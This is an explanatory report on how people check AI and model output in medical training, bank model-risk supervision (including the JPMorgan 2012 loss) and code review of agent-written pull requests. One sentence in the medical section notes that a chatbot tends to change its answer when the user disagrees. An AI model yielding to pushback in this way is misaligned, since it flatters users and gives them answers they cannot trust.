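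A trainee can't learn to check a chatbot by copying a senior doctor who never uses one. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, describe a supervisor who sees a trainee busy with his phone before he presents a complicated patient. The supervisor isn't comfortable with AI and worries that it "knows" more than she does, so she may well say nothing. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for hospital doctors who teach, warns that residents (doctors in specialist training) will then use AI badly and in private.

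Trainees who are quick with a chatbot may still be poor judges of its answers. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's errors about clinical cases. Not all trainees are experienced users, either. *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, a survey of resident physicians in Japan, found that they made limited use of generative AI for searching and did not know enough about it. Often, then, the supervisor is better at judging whether an answer is good medicine, even though the trainee is better at getting one.

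### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish three ways that relying on AI could harm a doctor's abilities. Deskilling is the loss of a skill the doctor already had. For example, a doctor with years of practice at finding growths in the bowel might get worse at it after working with software that marks them. Never-skilling is the failure to develop an essential skill. A resident who has always asked a chatbot for the possible diagnoses might be unable to list them alone. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors or biases. A resident might believe an AI's wrong explanation of how a drug works and prescribe accordingly for years.

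A doctor's earlier record could reveal deskilling, but a never-skilled doctor has no such record and may look competent for as long as the tool is available. Mis-skilling is the most likely of the three to pass directly between colleagues, since a resident who learned a wrong explanation from a chatbot can teach it to students who never used the chatbot.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. As part of a larger trial, the centres used it on some days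 and not on others.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the doctors were getting used to the software. Beforehand, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

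On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3%. This was also lower than before anyone had used AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials had led people to expect a rise of about 8 points. Either the doctors had become less observant even with the software's help, or something else had changed.

Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. The study did not count screening examinations, which weakens this explanation. If the new patients replaced people who would have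 come for screening, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. A change in the type of patient seems the more serious possibility. People from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, and the researchers did not know why 37% of all patients had come.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacked withdrawal times (how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out), which would have helped to show whether the doctors had begun to hurry. Osmani doubts that anyone with 27 years' experience loses a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for the software's mark may look less carefully when working without it. That lapse in checking would be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

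A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

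| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Neither group did clearly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues note that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may fade once the software is gone.

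The Norwegian result is more reassuring about experienced doctors than about trainees. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss of skill. Each of them had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial could not show what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day.

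### Evidence about trainees

*Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) contrasts the Polish study with a report that radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI, but gives no figures. Laurah Turner, who directs AI education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, tells Cottingham that the two studies are not comparable because their participants, specialties and designs differed. It also matters whether the residents improved only while using AI or also did better afterwards without it.

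*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' share fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a tool in clinical use would have, so these falls are a poor guide to the size of the problem in practice. But they do suggest that knowledge of the work, which supervisors have and trainees lack, gives some protection against a tool's errors.

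Nobody has yet shown that never-skilling happens in medicine. According to Developments Today, a 2026 perspective article in *Nature Medicine* acknowledges this and bases its warning about never-skilling on theories of learning and early signs from outside medicine. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School, who co-wrote the article, told Cottingham that students may never learn to reason because the AI supplies the answers, may not know when to trust an answer and when to verify it, and may stop noticing their own uncertainty.

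The article proposes teaching in a fixed order. Students first show that they can reason through cases without AI, then practise finding and correcting its errors, and finally use it with patients under supervision. The order makes sense, because people can't check an answer in a subject they haven't learned. It would be hard to enforce, though, because many students have already started on the last stage by themselves. Ochsner's slides cite a 2026 national survey in which 88.7% of American medical students used ChatGPT, but only 31.6% had any formal teaching that involved AI.

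### DEFT-AI in one case

Abdulnour and colleagues propose DEFT-AI, a method for trainees who already use the tools. The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use. The method adapts an older way of questioning trainees about their cases. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the review, describes what the supervisor does at each step.

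*Half-Using AI Is Worse Than Not Using It at All*, a newsletter for researchers from Rising Researcher Academy, describes a situation in which a supervisor could teach this checking. A senior resident examines a patient with chest pain, quietly types the case into ChatGPT, and brings the supervisor a confidently worded, well-organised list of possible diagnoses. Suppose the patient is a 45-year-old woman with a sharp pain that gets worse when she breathes in. Her chest is sore to the touch, and her leg is in plaster because she broke her ankle three weeks ago. The chatbot lists a strained chest wall first and a blood clot in the lungs, which can kill, fifth.

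In the diagnosis step, the supervisor asks the resident to summarize the case and say what he suspected before he used the chatbot. She then asks which tool he used, what he typed, whether he tested the answer with further questions, and whether it added to his own list or replaced it. He reads out his prompt, which doesn't mention the ankle because he had thought it irrelevant.

She then asks for the evidence for and against a strained chest wall. The resident cites the chatbot's answer that soreness makes a clot unlikely. She asks how he verified that, and he says he hasn't. They check a clinical guideline, which lists a recent leg fracture as a strong risk factor for clots. Soreness doesn't rule out a clot, so they arrange tests for one before continuing the discussion. A supervisor who suspects that a trainee relies too much on the tool can also ask the trainee to work through the whole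 case again without it.

For feedback, the resident first says what he would do differently, and the supervisor builds on his answer. He had forgotten a risk factor. He had also given the chatbot only the facts he thought mattered, so it could not correct his omission. The supervisor then teaches both the medical point and the point about AI. The resident can help with the second by adding the ankle to his prompt and showing her how the list changes.

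Finally, she recommends how he should use AI from now on. Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish two styles. A "centaur" gives some tasks to the AI and keeps the critical decisions, while a "cyborg" works with the AI throughout a task and refines its output step by step. They advise trainees to work as centaurs when the stakes are high or the case is uncertain, and as cyborgs on routine, low-risk tasks. For chest pain, the resident should write down his own list before he opens the chatbot. Ochsner's slides call this "commit-then-consult" and suggest that supervisors announce it as a rule on the first day.

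The supervisor in this example found the error without knowing how a language model works. She used medical knowledge and a few questions that would suit any source of advice. But she relied on the resident to tell her what he had typed. This could be the method's weak point, since people lose others' trust when they admit to using AI, and residents will probably tell a supervisor about fewer of their prompts if she reacts with contempt.

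The American professional society for allergy specialists (AAAAI, 2026) already recommends DEFT-AI to doctors who train fellows. The University of British Columbia's *Generative AI in Clinical Reasoning & Documentation* (2026) turns it into questions that medical students ask themselves, such as whether they could defend their conclusion aloud to their supervisor. The guide also forbids students to let AI generate a list of diagnoses independently. This ban protects beginners from never-skilling, but it also gives students who break it a reason to hide the prompt that their supervisor most needs to see.

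### Whether training makes doctors check more

No published trial appears to have tested whether DEFT-AI makes trainees check AI output more often or catch more of its errors. Research on other kinds of training gives little reason to assume it does.

The most direct test is a randomised trial that Sánchez describes. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's suggestions on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions, so the course didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice. It may still have helped, since the trial didn't include untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

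*Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute workshop in which residents gave the same invented case to chatbots of their choice and found that the answers often differed. They learned to check whether an answer stays the same when they rephrase the question, whether trusted sources confirm it, and whether it suits the particular patient. The share of respondents who felt confident that they could appraise AI output rose from 60.4% of 53 before the workshop to 79.5% of 44 afterwards, and the share concerned about inaccurate output rose from 69.8% to 88.6%.

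More concern might lead residents to check more, but more confidence could lead them to check less if their ability hasn't improved. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't track individuals, and they didn't observe whether anyone checked more answers on the ward.

A trainee's confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer needs checking. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 111 medical students answered 25 exam questions. Some had no help, some had accurate explanations from a language model, and some had plausible but misleading ones. Accurate explanations did not improve their answers, misleading ones made them worse, and students who had read the misleading ones tended to feel confident whether they were right or wrong. A trainee who feels certain has little reason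 to check, so a supervisor's routine question could be useful because it doesn't depend on the trainee having doubts.

Ong and colleagues compare this trial with a study of 372 senior students who used AI for a year on hospital rotations, supervised by experienced doctors. Students who engaged more with AI later rated their understanding of it higher, and those with a better understanding rated their critical thinking higher. Supervision might explain why AI seemed to help these students but not those in the trial, but the students assessed themselves, and there was no unsupervised group to compare them with. Testing how well supervised and unsupervised students catch planted errors would be far more informative.

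### When juniors teach seniors

A hospital could instead ask its residents to teach senior doctors about AI. Kellogg, Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues (2024) give reasons for caution in *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*. In summer 2023, they interviewed 78 junior management consultants who had just used GPT-4 in an experiment on business problems. The researchers asked what risks the juniors' managers might see in the technology and how the juniors would deal with those risks.

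The juniors' advice often differed from what experts recommended. Some of it reflected a shallow understanding of what the technology could do. The juniors also tended to suggest changing how people work rather than how the system is designed, and they focused on single projects rather than the whole firm or the companies that supply the AI. In a hospital, similar advice might be to tell a team to double-check the chatbot's drug doses. An expert might prefer a tool that takes doses from an approved database, which would protect every team, including those that forget to check.

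These consultants had only brief experience of a new tool, and today's residents may know much more. Experts' advice on a fast-changing technology can also be wrong, and the interviews recorded what juniors would recommend, not what happened when anyone followed that advice. Still, the result is consistent with the medical students' failure to notice a model's errors. By Kellogg and colleagues' standard, DEFT-AI is also a limited remedy, because it changes one conversation at a time and doesn't change the tool.

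Juniors who teach seniors may also learn less themselves, as happened in most of the "inverted apprenticeships" that Beane and Anthony studied. A supervisor who hands every AI task to the resident who is good at it would give that resident more practice with the chatbot and less with patients. In the chest pain case, the resident shows the supervisor how his prompt works while defending a diagnosis, so both of them learn. This depends on trainees still bringing their cases to a person. Some engineers at Anthropic report less mentoring now that colleagues take their questions to Claude.

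### What seniors can pass on

Supervisors can teach trainees to question an AI tool without mastering it themselves. One of the three questions suggested for ward rounds in Ochsner's slides, "How did you verify what it told you?", works for any chatbot and will still apply when the next version comes out. If a supervisor asks it about every case, trainees will probably start to prepare an answer, and others in the room will hear what counts as an acceptable one. The question can therefore make checking a norm for the group as well as test one person. Nobody has measured whether residents keep checking when they move to a supervisor who doesn't ask.

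The question should also apply to the supervisor's own advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. A resident who drops the chatbot's answer only because a senior doctor disapproves of it is deferring to a different source rather than learning to check.

Seniors can also teach standards of evidence, such as which sources deserve trust, what would count against a diagnosis, and how much certainty a dangerous treatment requires. Only one of the three checks in Stephenson's workshop, rephrasing the prompt, requires any skill with a chatbot. The other two, comparing an answer with a guideline and fitting it to the patient, are ordinary parts of a doctor's work, and seniors have done them for far longer than their trainees.

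Such standards can make a supervisor too sceptical when the tool is right. In a trial of 50 physicians described by Sánchez, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but the researchers suggest that some may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression. A supervisor who questions residents only when they agree with the chatbot would encourage that mistake. Residents should also have to explain why they rejected its advice.

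Residents can teach their supervisors about some of a particular tool's faults, for instance that a chatbot tends to change its answer when the user disagrees. But both may miss a fault that shows up only across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, so questions on a ward round would not have revealed the error rate.

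## Bank rules on checking models and the JPMorgan loss of 2012

American hospitals adopted the sepsis program before anyone independent had tested it. In 2011, US bank supervisors had told banks to have people with no stake in a model test it before the bank relied on it. Less than a year later, JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, approved a new risk model that ran on faulty spreadsheets. In 2012 the bank lost about $6.2 billion on the trades whose risk the model was supposed to measure.

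### The duty to challenge a model

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the guidance together. The Federal Reserve issued it as letter SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017 with technical changes. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) is a later copy. The supervisors called the contents of the guidance "supervisory expectations", but it was not a law.

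US regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, but not one that drafts a letter to the borrower.

The central idea was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they work separately from the developers and the bank rewards them for the quality of their reviews. To be competent, they need technical skill and some knowledge of the business that uses the model. They get influence from formal authority, standing in the organisation and the support of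 senior managers. If they lack influence, the bank may use a model even after they correctly report a fault in it.

The supervisors also set out who should check what, and when:

| Who checks | What they check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether each part works as intended, and which inputs make the model unreliable | While they build it |
| Validators, who normally neither built the model nor use it | Its design, assumptions, data, code and reports | Before first use, and after any material change |
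| Staff who monitor the model | Its forecasts against what happened, and cases in which users overrode it | Throughout its use |
| The bank | Whether the model still works and earlier validation is still sufficient | At least once a year |

Developers and users could do some of the validation themselves if someone independent critically reviewed their work. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until those deficiencies were fixed.

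The supervisors did not expect a model's users to question it enough. Users know the business and may notice odd results, but the FDIC text warns that they are less likely to object to a result that benefits them. They may also conclude that a model is safe simply because decisions based on it have turned out well so far.

### A risk model approved under pressure

JPMorgan's loss arose in its Chief Investment Office, which invested money the bank did not need for lending. The office traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its positions grew from $4 billion in January 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012, according to documents in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a hearing record from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

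The bank limited such trading partly through value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If a portfolio's value at risk is $100 million at the 95% level, the portfolio should lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. Under the bank's rules, a unit that exceeded a limit had to reduce its exposure immediately unless the people responsible for the limit granted an exception.

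In January 2012, the credit portfolio pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit. The office could lower the figure by selling positions or by measuring their risk differently, and it already had a new model awaiting approval. The writer of one internal email about the model advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR", the bank's quantitative research group. The writer of another estimated that the new method would put the office's value at risk at about $76 million instead of more than $115 million, and expected approval the following Monday, after which the "limit issues should therefore cease".

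The bank approved the model, and the reported risk fell by half overnight, according to the Senate report as quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. In May, chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank considered the new model inadequate and had returned to the old one, according to Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan's Trading Debacle*. Under the old model, the office's average value at risk in the first quarter was $129 million, almost twice what the bank had first published.

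Part of the fault lay in a spreadsheet. The bank's own task force found that an error in a formula had lowered the calculated risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, describes the error as dividing by a sum instead of an average. The spreadsheet was supposed to express each change in a rate as a share of the average of the old and new rates:

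intended: (new rate − old rate) ÷ ((new rate + old rate) ÷ 2)

actual: (new rate − old rate) ÷ (new rate + old rate)

If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the intended formula gives a change of 3.9%, but the one actually used gives 2.0%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum halved every change and made the market look half as volatile as it was. The error may not explain the whole fall in reported risk, because the new method also differed from the old one by design.

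If gains and losses follow a bell curve, halving the estimated volatility means that a loss the model expects on one day in 20 will occur on about one day in five. The process had other weaknesses besides the formula. Staff entered trading data by hand every day, and Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* reports that some of the numbers were out of date and that nobody had properly checked the formulas.

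Comparing forecasts with results, as the 2011 guidance recommended, could have exposed an error of this size within weeks. Over 20 trading days, losses should exceed a correct model's estimate about once, and they would do so four or more times only 1.6% of the time. If the model halved the volatility, about four such losses would be normal. But the comparison works only if the bank records its losses honestly, and according to an internal email from April 2012, the traders had valued their positions at "the most advantageous levels".

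### Who could have objected

The person who knew the model best was in a poor position to challenge it. The Senate report, as Insider Monkey quotes it, found that the man who operated the model had also developed it, at the request of the manager whose portfolio it measured.

The bank's model reviewers had more independence. They noticed that staff ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets, and they called the process "error prone". The bank still approved the model and never automated the calculation. The reviewers knew enough to recognise a dangerous process, though they did not find the faulty formula. The emails show that the office under review wanted a quick approval, but not whether the reviewers lacked the influence to stop the model or thought the problem could wait.

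Risk managers inside the Chief Investment Office could also have objected. The task force found that some of them did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and that the office's chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built their positions. Other people in the bank had the skill to find mistakes, since Project Finance International reports that someone in another part of JPMorgan spotted an error in the office's value-at-risk calculation.

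Senior managers had warnings and the authority to act on them. The Senate report, as quoted by Common Dreams (2013), found that staff routinely reported breaches of the portfolio's risk limits to management, and that these breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit". Another of the bank's models indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, close to the eventual total, but a risk manager dismissed it. Each time the bank raised a limit, it made the next breach easier to accept, as NASA had done when it set limits on O-ring damage.

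The bankers in Anthony's partitioned groups tended to accept models without question, but the office's staff did question some models. The Senate report found that traders, risk staff and analysts frequently attacked the accuracy of the risk measures, but they did so to argue that the portfolio was safer than it looked, and they proposed changes that would lower the figures. The office would have scored well if a manager had judged its checking by the number of questions staff asked, but how often they questioned results they liked would have been a more informative measure.

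The evidence about what happened is unusually good, because investigators published internal emails as well as people's later accounts. JPMorgan Chase published the report of its own task force, which had a reason to blame clerical mistakes and poor judgment rather than misconduct. In a July presentation, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the task force had already called the office's judgment, execution and escalation "poor" and admitted that scrutiny had not kept up with the growing complexity of its trades. The Senate staff, who had no such interest in protecting the bank, also criticised the model and its spreadsheets.

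The case is weaker evidence about what the error caused. The traders, not the model, chose the positions, and managers had already ignored other warnings. A correct spreadsheet might only have produced another warning that they ignored. It is also a single case that became famous because the checks failed. When a reviewer stops a bad model, no loss or Senate hearing draws attention to it, so this case cannot show how often the guidance worked.

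### What carries over to AI

JPMorgan's model was a set of human-written statistical formulas, not an AI system. Anyone with access to the spreadsheet could have clicked on the faulty cell and seen the mistake. Once corrected, the formula would have stayed correct until someone changed it.

A language model has no such cell to inspect. It can give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may change it without involving the bank. Validators can test it on many examples and estimate how often it fails, but one correct answer does not guarantee that the next will be correct. Much of its output is also text, and validators cannot compare a summary of a loan file with later events as directly as they can compare a forecast loss with the actual loss. Users therefore have to do more of the checking themselves, each time they use the tool, even though the supervisors did not trust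 them to challenge convenient results.

The pressure on reviewers does carry over to AI tools. A team that needs an AI agent's work by Friday has the same reasons the Chief Investment Office had to hurry its reviewers and to examine unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. These pressures come from what people stand to gain, so they don't depend on how the tool works.

### The guidance in late 2026

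The 2011 guidance is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026, the three supervisors replaced it with a shorter text, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the documents they withdrew. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also known as SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge. Challengers still need expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. But the supervisors loosened much of what surrounded it:

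| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks generally; in the FDIC's version, mostly those with at least $1 billion in assets | Mostly banks with more than $30 billion |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
| Use before validation is complete | When validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data, with other controls | Also for "an urgent business need", with attention to the model's limits and suitable controls |
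| Users' overrides | Banks should record and analyse them | Not mentioned |
| Spreadsheets | Those built by users are "particularly prone to model risk" | Simple arithmetic in them does not count as a model |
| A bank that does not comply | Falls short of "supervisory expectations" | Faces no supervisory criticism for that alone |

A value-at-risk model would count as a model even in a spreadsheet, because it is based on statistical theory. But in January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office could have described its breached limit as an urgent business need. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models, although the bank may already have lost money by the time they do.

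The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the supervisors describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", but it does cover other kinds of AI. For example, it applies to a neural network that scores loan applications but not to a chatbot that summarises them. The supervisors left each bank to decide on suitable controls for excluded tools under its own risk management. They also said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

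In November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general, so the framework also covers ordinary systems. The OCC advises examiners to consider what a system is allowed to do more than how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

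Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's two ways of keeping people involved. With a human in the loop, somebody approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, somebody watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice can depend on the possible harm, whether an action is reversible, and how many actions the system takes. The OCC also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

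The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely because it shows what an examiner may ask. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have a similar set of questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group.

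Examiners are thus getting more questions to ask about AI and less power to criticise banks. In August, the OCC and FDIC told them to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked supervisors to drop policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The argument for the narrower approach is that when examiners write up every missing document, a bank has less time to deal with the risks that could make it fail. JPMorgan's breached limits would have counted as material under any interpretation, but a reviewer's complaint about manual spreadsheets might have looked like paperwork.

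### How banks check AI in practice

By June 2026, supervisors had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were "relying on existing risk-management frameworks to guide their use of AI", as Quartz (2026) reports. Neither her remark nor the examiners' framework shows how often an analyst opens the source behind an AI summary or how many errors a loan officer catches. These figures will matter more as the tools become more independent. JPMorgan, for example, planned to introduce agents in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention.

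The framework is itself a small example of checking in practice. The OCC disclosed that it had prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human had "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. As with a merged pull request at Microsoft, the approval does not show how thorough the review was.

Records of overrides would be more informative. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to note when staff ignored, altered or reversed a model's output, find out why, and track whether the staff had been right. If staff often overrode a model, or consistently improved on it, the model probably needed revision. A low override rate is harder to interpret. If loan officers overrule an AI tool on ten of 1,000 applications, the tool may be excellent, or the officers may be approving its recommendations without reading the files.

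Later results only partly resolve this, because the bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays if an officer grants a loan against the tool's advice, but never learns whether the borrower would have repaid if the officer refuses a loan the tool recommended. Planting a few known errors among the recommendations, as researchers did with the trained physicians, would show how carefully officers check them, even if they rarely need to overrule the tool.

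### What a rule needs from people

Rules can require a bank to list its models, review each one before use and record who approved it. JPMorgan had much of this in 2012, including reviewers, risk limits and regular reports of breaches. The rules ensured that people who could act on the problem learned of it, but did not make them act.

A rule can also make it safer to object. A junior reviewer who tells a powerful trading desk "I don't trust this spreadsheet" is setting their opinion against the desk's. It is easier to say that the bank may not use the model until it is fixed, because the desk then has to argue with regulators too. The 2026 guidance may have weakened that argument, since the desk can now reply that regulators won't criticize the bank for non-compliance alone. A bank can restore the argument by writing the stricter requirement into its own policy. This will work only if senior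 managers support the first reviewer who enforces it against a profitable desk, because colleagues will learn more about the policy from the outcome of that dispute than from its wording.

The 2011 guidance suggested judging reviewers' influence by whether the bank had changed its models, or how it used them, because of their findings. A bank could apply the same test to its reviews of AI tools. If one proposed tool in ten has a serious fault, there is about a 1.5% chance that 40 in a row have none. Reviewers who approved 40 in a row without requiring a change would therefore almost certainly have missed a serious fault, or found one and been unable to get it fixed.

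## Rules for reviewing code written by AI

Bank supervisors wanted someone other than a model's developer to examine the model before the bank relied on it. Most software teams have a similar practice called code review, in which a colleague reads and comments on a pull request and the author revises it until the colleague approves. AI agents now write so much code that many teams struggle to review it all this way, and teams disagree about which rule should replace it.

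### What code review is for

Houck (2026) points out in *What are code reviews even for?* that besides looking for errors, teams use review to share knowledge of the code, build joint ownership of it and show junior engineers how experienced ones think. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) write in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that expecting a review also encourages code authors to keep their standards high.

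Newcomers can see how colleagues review code, unlike most checking of AI output, because reviewers write their questions down. Suppose a new engineer submits code that calculates the average value of a day's orders, and a senior colleague asks what happens on a day with no orders. The newcomer finds that the program crashes because it divides by zero, and will probably test for that next time without a reminder. Anyone else who reads the discussion can learn the same thing. But if the senior colleague approves 900 lines in a minute without comment, readers can learn that nobody expects a more careful review.

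*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory of how agents affect review. Part of the theory describes a vicious cycle in which reviewers with too much to read start to skim, so they learn less about the code and get less practice at finding faults, and their later reviews get worse. Engineers who write little code may also never learn to find faults. One practitioner asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" The researchers offer the theory for others to test. It is based on the beliefs of people who post online, and a language model did much of the sorting.

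### More code than reviewers can read

At Meta, lines per change merged by human engineers rose by 106% in a year, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to agents. If both figures describe the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the figure, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. A long queue gives reviewers a reason to read less carefully, but the longer waits don't show that they do.

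A LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe suggests that other companies have the same problem. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and that 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written. Only 14% said their organisations had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if human reviewers look overstretched.

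Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47% doesn't mean that nearly half of these organisations have stopped reading code. But a manual review can be shallow. When asked how well they understood such code, 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

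Another 42% of respondents said their organisations applied guidelines inconsistently, and another 42% said each team decided for itself. So in most of these workplaces, what a newcomer learns about checking AI-written code probably depends on the team they join.

Distrusting the tool doesn't guarantee that developers will check its code either. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it. So at least 48% of respondents did not fully trust the code but sometimes committed it unchecked.

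### One developer and an agent

A widely repeated figure suggests that most agent-written code never gets a second human reader. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents kill team collaboration* (2026) reports that the same developer both reviewed and modified the AI's work in 79% of agents' pull requests. The figure comes from Raida's *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), which covers 25,264 pull requests that three agents produced in 2,361 popular open-source projects between May and July 2025. In that study, 19,488 pull requests fit this pattern, which is 77% rather than 79%, but the difference hardly matters.

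Raida's 19,488 pull requests were each supposedly "reviewed and modified" by one developer, but most have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined the larger dataset they came from. Of its 33,596 pull requests, 20,621 had no recorded review and another 7,625 had been reviewed only by agents, which leaves 5,350 with a recorded review by a person. Even if all 5,350 were among Raida's, at least 14,138 of Raida's pull requests had no recorded human review. Raida also used records of who merged or closed each pull request, so many of these developers probably count as reviewers because they merged the code. The data can't show whether they read it first without leaving a comment.

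"Modified" is uncertain too. Codex and Claude Code, two of the three agents, open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). Raida filtered out commits that carried an agent's name, but an unlabelled agent commit could be mistaken for the developer's own work.

Having only one reviewer may reflect a small team rather than carelessness. In Raida's data, projects with five or fewer contributors averaged far more agent pull requests than larger ones, and someone who maintains a project alone has no colleague to ask.

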